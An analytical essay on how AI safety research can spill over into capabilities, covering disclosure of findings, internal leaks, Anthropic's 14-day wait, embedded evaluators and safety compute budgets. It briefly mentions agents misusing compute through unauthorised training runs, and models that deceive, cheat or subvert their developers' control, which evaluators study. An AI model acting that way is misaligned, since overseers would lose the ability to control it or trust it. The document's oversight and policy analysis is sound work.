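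Agents produce working programs that already have scores, so their findings come with evidence. The argument that ideas are harmless without evidence may be right about most forum posts, but it gives little reassurance about agents.

In another discussion, a participant pointed out that labs may not want to publish their work on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models on tasks that people can't easily judge, because this research is quite useful for capabilities. Someone else asked whether a trusted intermediary could decide which details were safe to share. The intermediary could tell developer B that developer A has a fix for B's problem, or pass on the fix without the general technique behind it. Nobody explained how this would work. The intermediary would need technical staff able to understand the findings, and it would soon hold the secrets of several companies,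 making it a target for theft.

Independent evaluators who already work inside AI companies might be able to pass findings between developers. But in METR's work at Anthropic, the company redacted the evidence METR found most informative, which suggests that developers would allow evaluators to share very little.

### When disclosure helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing research does more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain most if they lacked the knowledge and there is a good defence that is easy to spread.

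Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to make a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. At the far extreme, publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker against nuclear attack. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant share of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws.

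Shevlane and Dafoe analyze deliberate misuse, with an appendix on people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of its risks. Capability spillover is closer to the appendix case. The "attacker" would be a developer who uses a finding to build a more powerful model without making it correspondingly safer, and the defenders would be safety teams, evaluators and governments. Shevlane and Dafoe did not apply their framework this way.

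A general training gain is poorly suited to the conditions for disclosure, because no patch can undo a method that makes training 30% cheaper. Publication does have some defensive value. A government that regulates models by their training compute needs to know when the same amount of compute starts to produce a stronger model, although it needs only the size of the gain and not the method.

Elicitation methods are better suited to private disclosure before publication. An evaluator who knows the best prompt or scaffold can find a dangerous ability before a model's release, and the company can then improve its safeguards or postpone the launch. Evaluators are few and easy to reach, so a developer could share the method with them before publishing it.

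Attacks on monitoring programs resemble software flaws, but fixes for them may not last. Grover's developers found that once a detector had removed the fake articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. A developer could share the attacks with other companies that use similar monitors and publish only the improved training method.

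Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain most from a publication because they can apply the knowledge but could not have found it themselves. A highly capable group would have made the discovery anyway, and a weak one can't use it. For a new post-training method, the people in this zone are probably smaller companies and developers of open models.

Who benefits from a publication depends partly on what it includes. Code mainly helps less capable groups, because experts can rebuild it from a paper, while a deep insight also helps experts who had missed it. Publishing a paper without its code would therefore do little to stop a rival at the frontier. Withholding code probably offers less protection now than in 2020, since agents can write it. Papers by agents may reveal even more than papers by people, because the August rules required enough detail to reproduce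 each run.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common reason for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. If every developer publishes because another is about to, everything comes out, and sooner than it otherwise would. Shevlane and Dafoe's position partly conflicts with using redundancy to judge a finding. However, they do count the chance that would-be users will discover the method themselves, and a rediscovery test with fresh agents would measure something close to that.

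### Leaks inside the company

In the April study, agents posted findings to a forum and uploaded their code to a shared store. Wen and colleagues tried several ways of sharing the findings. Copying every finding into each agent's workspace worked better than having agents query a central database, because agents came across results they would not have known to search for.

The design that was best for research makes findings harder to contain. A database can hide an entry or block a query, but once nine workspaces have a copy of a finding, removing it means searching all of them. Deleting the workspaces would not be enough either, because Wen and colleagues kept the important logs elsewhere so that agents couldn't accidentally erase them. A developer could still hold back flagged findings before copying them, but this would slow research.

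Logs become much harder to contain if the developer trains later agents on them, as Wen and colleagues suggest. The company can control who opens a log file, but training may build the finding into a model, and anyone who uses that model for capabilities research could then benefit without having seen the log. If the company trains its general models on the logs, its customers could benefit too.

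The company could leave flagged logs out of the training data, but an unflagged log may contain most of the same method, recorded as a failed attempt. It could also train a separate model only for safety research, but this would be expensive at the frontier, and the company would have to keep capabilities teams from using the model.

Even a perfectly contained finding may be rediscovered. A company's safety and capabilities agents often run on the same model, so a capabilities agent could reach the finding in the same way the safety agent did.

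People also carry findings between teams. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had left the main capabilities teams in recent months to work on safety and security. More than 100 others were following in November, including some of the company's most senior capabilities leads. This is good for safety research, and the new arrivals should be unusually good at recognising capability-relevant findings. But any who later return to their old teams will remember what they saw. A company could make them wait before returning, though a few months would help only with findings that lose their value quickly.

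### Leaks to the outside world

Anthropic released code for both of its studies, so much of that work can no longer be contained. Other developers can copy the environments and run their own searches, and Anthropic can't recall the copies.

Staff also leave for other companies, and they remember which methods worked. Courts in California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, generally don't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

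A finding is probably easier to steal than a model. Companies concentrate on protecting their models' weights, which are enormous files that a thief has to move unnoticed, whereas the pseudocode for EM Posterior fits on a page. Constantin reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which should help protect findings as well as weights but doesn't prevent someone from describing the method in conversation.

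Even a vague description can be enough for others to work out a finding. Forum users discussing secrecy in AI cited Howard Morland, an activist who worked out much of the hydrogen bomb's design in the late 1970s from interviews with former weapons scientists and public sources, including encyclopedia drawings. The US Department of Energy tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing his article, which many people took as a sign that he was at least partly right. The case against the magazine weakened when it emerged that a students' encyclopedia had already printed some of the supposedly secret information.

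The same could happen to an AI company. If it publishes regularly on one kind of post-training and then suddenly stops, competitors may guess that it has found something. A team that heard "we fixed this with data alone" would not need to test dozens of training objectives. A developer with agents can try hundreds of versions of a half-described method in a few days, whereas rebuilding a bomb takes materials and factories. An unadvertised paper is also less likely to go unread now that agents can read the whole literature, which weakens one commenter's suggestion that a broad and crowded field offers some protection.

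### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has started to experiment with a different kind of barrier. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal limit on how quickly companies can use AI models to improve their successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). For a set period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competitive pressure on AI companies. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

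Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the company kept to a 14-day wait throughout a period of very rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

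The rule restricts what people may do with a model but doesn't cover findings. As described, it appears to let safety agents run on the new model from the first day. The April agents reached their best result within five days, so a similar team could finish two such searches during the wait. If either search produced a general training method, the rule would not stop a capabilities team from immediately using it with an older model. Safety research could become an unintended way around the wait.

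Still, the experiment suggests that an internal barrier is workable because a company can control access to a model on its own servers, log each use, and lift the restriction on a fixed date. Staff then don't have to judge every request from scratch, but they do have to decide which models advance the frontier and which projects aim to improve future models. The second decision is hard for the same reasons that sorting findings is hard.

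A company could also use a fixed date for findings, keeping each flagged result from its capabilities teams for, say, 60 days. If a result leaked, though, the company couldn't make people forget it, whereas it can revoke access to a model. The delay would also become less effective each time a stronger model became available for capabilities research, because that model might rediscover the withheld result in an afternoon.

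### The cost to everyone else's models

The main objection to withholding a safety method is that other developers can't use it to make their models safer. Anthropic's founding strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", relies partly on publishing safety methods so that other companies can adopt them. If the least careful developer poses the greatest danger, a method that makes only Claude safer may hardly reduce that danger.

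Supporters of secrecy reply that a careless developer will take the capability gain and ignore the safety benefit. A developer can do this when the two are separable, as with a label-correction method that works equally well on labels for flattery and for algebra. The argument is less convincing when one training run produces both. Some spillover could also help safety methods spread, because developers may adopt a safety method that improves performance, but would adopt one that makes a model worse at its job only out of conscience or because of regulation.

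A compromise is to publish the part that protects people and withhold the general technique. The 2,400 examples that made the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 safer might be suitable for release, since a dataset about deception and flattery has few other uses. In the August study, though, the gain on sycophancy depended mainly on the training objective, so publishing only the data would have left out most of what worked.

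Only a few companies train frontier models, so sharing a finding privately with them would protect a large share of users, but they are also the companies best able to use it to build a stronger model. Evaluators are less likely to do that, and they could check whether the method works. This check matters because a mistake in a secret method may remain for a long time in the models of the company that developed it.

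The objection seems right for most of what agents have found so far. Their methods mainly recombine published techniques, so secrecy would slow capabilities research very little while depriving other developers of tested safety measures. When a finding brings a large general gain and little safety benefit, other people lose almost nothing if the developer withholds it. The decision is difficult when a finding would greatly advance both capabilities and safety. A short delay, with early access for evaluators, has an advantage in these cases because the developer can still publish later but cannot undo publication. MIRI recognised in 2018 that this advantage shrinks with time, because others have less time to build on the work and are more likely to find it themselves. The delay should therefore have an end date, after which the developer publishes unless someone makes a fresh case for waiting.

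## Who decides what happens to a finding inside an AI company

A 60-day delay works only if somebody has the authority to impose it and the capabilities teams have to comply. A company makes four decisions about each finding, and different people can make them.

| Decision | Who might make it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the finding count as capability-relevant? | An agent, a classifier, the team that found it or a reviewer | A wrong "no" lets the finding skip every later check |
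| Who may see it? | Research leads, security staff or the engineers who build the agents' forum | Capabilities teams learn of it before anyone has reviewed it |
| Does the company publish it? | Research leads, publication reviewers or lawyers | The company can't take it back |
| Does it go into the next model? | The people who run training, or the chief executive | Removing it may mean training the model again |

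Suppose a safety lead labels a new method capability-relevant and a publication committee blocks the paper. Unless someone has also restricted access inside the company, the people best able to use the method can still learn about it. The head of post-training, for example, could read about it on an internal forum and use it that week.

Sometimes nobody consciously makes these decisions. For example, the August forum shared every scored method automatically, so its design determined who would have access before any finding existed.

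### Powers over models and powers over findings

The leading companies' published rules for dangerous models assign powers to particular people. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They shared their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. Jared Kaplan became the officer in October 2024 while also serving as chief science officer, so he had responsibilities for both research and safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

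Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A safety committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability, approval is left to internal councils, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence.

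All these powers concern what a model can do. OpenAI's framework tracks whether models can improve AI systems, and Anthropic's policy had a threshold for automated AI research. But a cheaper way to correct training labels would not trigger a review under either. The officer or committee in charge could perhaps claim authority over such a finding, but the 2025 frameworks don't grant it.

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 essay, that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress. The essay treats capabilities and alignment as separate kinds of research and doesn't settle who decides what happens when a safety project produces a capability gain.

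In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made its Gemini models look bad. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish economic research with unwelcome results. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research.

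Neither report was about capability spillover from safety work. But a company that holds back papers for competitive reasons could easily hold back a safety method too, and the researchers who developed it might never learn which reason led to the decision.

### When a commercial secret is also a safety measure

A company profits from a capability-relevant finding when its own models use it and its rivals' models don't, so withholding the finding is good for business whatever the motive. A reviewer who fears faster AI progress and one who wants to stay ahead of OpenAI would both decide not to publish it.

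Outsiders can learn more about a company's motives from how it handles a finding internally than from its decision not to publish. If a finding is too dangerous to publish because it would speed up AI development, the company's own capabilities teams could use it for the same purpose. A company that withholds it from them too gives up a commercial advantage, which is good evidence that it is worried about safety. A company might sincerely believe that it would use the finding more responsibly than its rivals, but that is also the most profitable thing for it to believe, so outsiders have reason to ask for evidence.

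A dispute over METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed shows how hard the motives are to separate, although the redacted material was evidence about the company, not safety findings. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

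Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She called the redacted information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could speed up other developers. The two reasons are nearly the same for information of this kind, since whatever helps a rival build better models also reduces Anthropic's advantage. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

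Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so the worry about accelerating other developers justifies refusing his request only if the committee might leak the material.

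Redaction can also make a company's account of itself sound more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

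A company could likewise publicly describe a newly discovered method as a modest efficiency gain while its own staff think the gain might be large. Only someone who had read both the public and internal accounts would notice.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Publication also brings in outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees do from faster progress. It also lets readers judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Cotra accepts that some evidence will be redacted to protect intellectual property.

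If companies learn mostly from public documents, withholding a finding should contain it fairly well until someone leaks or rediscovers it. Cotra's argument is stronger for evidence about risk than for a training recipe, because outsiders often need to know only how large the gain is.

### The team, a reviewer or an outside body

The team that ran the agents can decide fastest and knows where to look in the code. But its members have reasons to release a finding, since they want credit for a paper and would like to see their method used in a real model. They may also be unable to tell whether the finding is new to the company, because that requires knowing the capabilities teams' unpublished work. Asking those teams would reveal the finding to them, but researchers who have moved from those teams to safety could judge it instead.

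A separate reviewer has less at stake in any one paper. A reviewer who sees findings from every project can also notice when two harmless-looking methods would work well together. But the reviewer is still an employee, and a chief executive who needs a better model by spring can overrule them. The company could reduce this pressure by having the reviewer report to a board committee and by requiring the chief executive to give written reasons for overruling a decision. At Anthropic, the trust could also receive those reasons.

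An outside body has the least to gain from a company's commercial success, but it needs technical staff and access to secrets, and it would be slow. If it made every decision, agents might produce findings faster than it could review them. It is better suited to checking a sample of decisions afterwards, or to hearing appeals when the reviewer and the research team disagree.

These arrangements can also be combined, because some decisions are easier to reverse than others. The company can lift a hold at any time, so one person's objection could be enough to impose it. Publishing a finding is permanent, and training a method into a model is nearly permanent, which is a reason to require both the research team and the reviewer to agree. The hold should apply to the company's own capabilities teams as well as the public, and end on the same date for both. Otherwise the company could follow the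 rule and still get the full commercial benefit of the finding.

### What the evaluators' agreements cover

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman then promised the same at OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These agreements come closest to an outside check on research decisions, and their terms vary considerably.

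Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six evaluators equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company can't veto their conclusions, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

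These terms are a clear improvement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors for its pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

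| Evaluator | Access | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, older terms | The internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access limited by agreed rules | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
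| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, studying the company's alignment tests | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI's critics think the pilot falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to something broader.

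None of these agreements appears to give an evaluator a say in what happens to a research finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can reveal this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. An agent's label-correction method could fall outside both projects.

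METR's role at Anthropic is broader. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's pledge that evaluators will verify whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and training processes. METR's staff have employee-like access and may well come across capability-relevant safety findings, but they can only verify commitments that Anthropic has made. If Anthropic committed in writing to keep flagged findings from its capabilities teams for 60 days, METR could check whether it did.

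Evaluators have also read material that a company withheld from the public, and they would need such access to check a company's decision to hold back a finding. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of Anthropic's February risk report that included five passages missing from the public version, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Google has taken part in one such exercise, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That report assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

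Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is too late to catch problems that arise during development. The same is true of spillover, because a capability-relevant method may already be part of the model by the time an evaluator tests it, and the test would not show where the gain came from.

Gyges doubts that METR can be a real check on Anthropic, because its staff have social ties to people at AI companies, there are too few of them, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given them. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Companies can also decline to take part. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported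 in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

Goodfire's position is more awkward because it has reportedly discussed an acquisition or partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's rules for assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, but a company hoping to sell itself to OpenAI would be a poor choice to decide which of OpenAI's secrets deserve protection.

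The evaluators are useful despite their limited powers. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly how OpenAI had restricted its work, and METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. With these rights, evaluators can't give readers the missing information, but they can prevent a company from passing off a partial account as complete.

### State laws and the 2025 recommendations

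American state laws on frontier AI are mostly about catastrophic risks and safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. A more efficient training method is not an incident under this law, and no provision requires a company to publish or withhold it. A developer may redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but it must describe the redaction, justify it as far as it can, and keep the original text for five years.

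The law could still affect a finding indirectly. A developer has to explain in its framework how it governs its safety processes and manages catastrophic risk from using models internally, so it could include its rules for findings there. An employee might also have legal protection for reporting a belief that the misuse of a finding was creating a catastrophic danger, but probably not for reporting only that a safety team had made the next model cheaper to train.

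New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require them. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework would probably have no reason to examine research findings unless the framework mentions them, so a written commitment would give the auditor something to check, as it would METR.

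Proposals for automated AI research leave much the same gap. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, drew on a workshop of 20 experts from several countries and made four recommendations:

1. Developers should thoroughly understand how their AI systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe, even if agents do the work.
2. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
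3. They should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from new capabilities that AI-accelerated research has produced.
4. They should protect critical AI software from theft by people or AI systems.

The first two apply by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point when losing its agents would hurt a company's productivity more than losing half of its software engineers and researchers. The other two apply once agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little extra computing power and little human help.

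None of the four recommendations settles who may classify, publish or use a finding. The one about understanding comes closest, because it implies that a company shouldn't train a model with an agent's method until its staff know how the method works. The one about governments would produce a warning about a dangerous capability, but perhaps only after the company had used the finding to create that capability. Clymer and colleagues also mention that international scientists had earlier called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance, but point out that nobody has made clear what meaningful approval would involve.

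### When an agent makes the first classification

If an agent or a classifier labels findings first, most of them never reach a person. People then make the important decisions earlier, when they define capability relevance, choose the model that applies the definition and set the threshold. In the invented example from the discussion of sorting, an engineer who raised the threshold from medium to high to clear a backlog would in effect have released seven more relevant findings without seeing any of them. Changing the threshold should therefore require the same approval as releasing a finding.

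Clymer and colleagues warn developers against relying on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. A "safety-only" label has a similar effect to safety evidence, though it isn't quite the same thing, because people take it to mean they don't need to look. The warning suggests letting the classifier place a hold by itself but allowing only a person to lift one.

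Unflagged findings are harder to deal with, because if a person had to approve each one, reviewers would be back to reading all 1,600. A company could let the classifier pass unflagged findings to other safety agents and still require human approval before anyone publishes them or uses them in a commercial model. Far fewer findings reach that stage, so reviewers could manage the work.

Someone also has to answer for mistakes. If a classifier clears a method that later speeds up the development of a dangerous model, the research team can say it followed the label, and the classifier's developers can say they never promised perfect accuracy. Making one person responsible for the findings the classifier releases would prevent this. That person would need a record of each label, the model version and threshold behind it, and anyone who overrode it.

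Automated labels make one kind of outside check easier. An evaluator could use the test with planted findings described earlier to learn how well the company's first line of review works. The evaluator wouldn't see any of the company's real findings, so the company couldn't object that the test would help its rivals.

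## How a safety compute budget can end up paying for capabilities research

Over a few years, the computing power a company budgets for safety research can end up going mostly to capabilities research, even though nobody set out to change the budget and the company still calls it a safety budget.

### How the drift happens

1. A company reserves some of its computing power for safety research.
2. Teams propose projects, and managers judge them by their scores, many of which also rise when a model simply becomes more capable.
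3. Projects that improve products as well as safety tend to show the clearest gains. They also have supporters elsewhere in the company, because a product team that likes a new grader will ask for the work to continue.
4. Managers renew these projects more often than others. A careful study of whether models hide their intentions may run for a year and produce nothing a product team can use.
5. Researchers notice which projects survive and propose more like them.
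6. Nobody has a reason to change the label, so the company reports the same safety budget as before.

Each decision can be reasonable, and small differences add up. In an invented example, safety-only projects and mixed projects (those that help both safety and capabilities) start with half the budget each. At every quarterly review, managers renew 70% of the safety-only work and 90% of the mixed work, then divide the freed compute in proportion to what each kind has left. The ratio of safety-only to mixed work after *n* reviews is

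$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^n$$

After four reviews the ratio is 0.37, so safety-only projects have 27% of the budget. After eight reviews they have 12%.

This is a hypothesis about incentives. Testing it would take several years of budgets broken down by project, which AI companies don't normally publish.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

The best-known promise of safety compute failed in a simpler way. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. The team's work would supplement OpenAI's existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer.

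Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to 20%. The team got a much smaller share of the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team's share was around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

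One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. If a company had 100,000 processors when it made such a promise, safety would get 20,000 of them for four years under the first reading and 5,000 under the second. Neither number would grow with the company, so if it had a million processors by the fourth year, 20,000 would be only 2% of them.

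Without a rule, the team depended on its leaders' influence. Kahn's sources said that when Ilya Sutskever left, the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for its compute. Most thought the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, although one said it had existed from the start.

The team didn't drift into capabilities research, because it never received the compute. But the wording of the 20% commitment would have allowed it. Many teams could contribute, and OpenAI had not defined what counted as a contribution, so the company could have nominally reached 20% by counting work its product teams were already doing.

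### Is product alignment safety work?

After the team disbanded, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about making future models safe. Kahn quotes them as wanting "harmony of safety and capabilities".

With this approach, "product alignment" may take up effort meant for harder problems. Product alignment makes current models more reliable, for instance by reducing flattery, false statements and refusals of harmless requests. Customers notice these faults, so a company has a commercial reason to fix them, and each fix improves the scores shown at the next budget review. Few customers ask for research on whether a much more capable model would still accept correction.

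The reply is that making deployed models reliable is real safety work. A chatbot that invents a drug dose can hurt someone today, and an agent that ignores its instructions can damage the computers it works on. Researchers also learn from real-world failures they would not have predicted. Altman and Brockman similarly wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Most of the faults in Anthropic's August study, such as deception and sycophancy, matter both to today's users and to people who worry about future models.

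The reply seems right about the work, but it doesn't settle which team's budget the computing should come from. Say a product team had planned to spend 100 hours of computing on reducing false statements. If the safety team takes over the project, the product team can use its 100 hours to make the model better at programming. The company has done no more safety research than it would have anyway, and the safety budget has in effect supplied the computing for capabilities research. An auditor who looked only at the safety team's projects would miss this, because the project itself was entirely about safety.

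### What companies have disclosed

For years, outsiders mostly had to count a lab's papers to judge how much of its research was about safety. A commenter on the forum post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* objected that paper counts can't show this, because labs publish little of their work on frontier language models.

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. About 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

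Anthropic called the 6% figure conservative because it left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage doesn't measure its total effort on safety.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to 凤凰网, safety research used 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work used 12% of all research and development compute. If the first version is right, safety's share of compute was about twice as large in AI-driven research as in research overall.

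In *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's figure for the new monitoring it introduced in August. The percentage happens to match the one in the 2023 pledge, but this compute is used to monitor models in use, not to research how to align future ones. A company could devote a lot of compute to monitoring and hardly any to alignment research.

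Neither disclosure is a promise about future research budgets. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post from November, asks for such a promise, tied to a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index well above those of today's best models. The 25% comes from a comparison with nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. ptd admits that this is "obviously, not enough" and hopes mainly to set a precedent.

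*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed safety shares Gan tested, the company loses little by committing to one before anyone knows how well safety research will work, "unless safety work also advances capability". Gan also finds that taking the extra safety compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. If some of the compute taken from customers were used for capabilities research instead, new capabilities would presumably arrive sooner.

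### What automation changes

When people did the research, a safety compute budget mostly paid for computing time for a team of a certain size. With agents, it pays for the research itself, at $22 per agent-hour in Anthropic's April study. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. One per cent of that would pay for about 2,800 searches the size of the April study, so if even a small part of the budget drifted toward capabilities, it could fund a great deal of capabilities research.

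Agents are also easy to move to other work. OpenAI had to reassign about 25 people when it disbanded the Superalignment team, but a company can move a thousand agents by giving them a new score to raise. It might do so for a week to meet a product deadline without considering it a policy change.

Such a change would be hard to see from outside. The public learned about OpenAI's broken pledge because researchers resigned and several people talked to a reporter, some afraid of losing their shares in the company. Agents wouldn't resign over a loss of compute, and a company could divert the compute they run on while keeping all of its safety staff.

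The agents' logs, however, would let a company check its safety budget more thoroughly than when much of the work happened in people's heads.

### Three ways to count 1,000 GPU-hours

The reported size of a safety budget depends heavily on the counting rule. Imagine a company that uses 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for all its AI research and development, of which 1,000 go to projects it labels as safety:

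- 400 hours go to testing whether models behave differently when they believe nobody is watching. This is safety-only work.
- 350 hours go to a method for correcting unreliable training labels, which the company uses for both honesty and maths. This is mixed work.
- 250 hours go to a program that grades computer code. It began as research on supervising models, but the company now uses it mainly to train better programmers, so the work is mainly capability-improving.

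One rule counts all work labeled as safety. Another counts work that has a safety purpose, whether safety-only or mixed, and a strict rule counts only the safety-only work. The table also shows a later year, in which the total budget is the same but the mix of work within it has changed.

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-only work | 400 hours | 200 hours |
| Mixed work | 350 hours | 400 hours |
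| Mainly capability-improving work | 250 hours | 400 hours |
| Reported safety share, by label | 10% | 10% |
| Reported safety share, by purpose | 7.5% | 6% |
| Reported safety share, strict rule | 4% | 2% |

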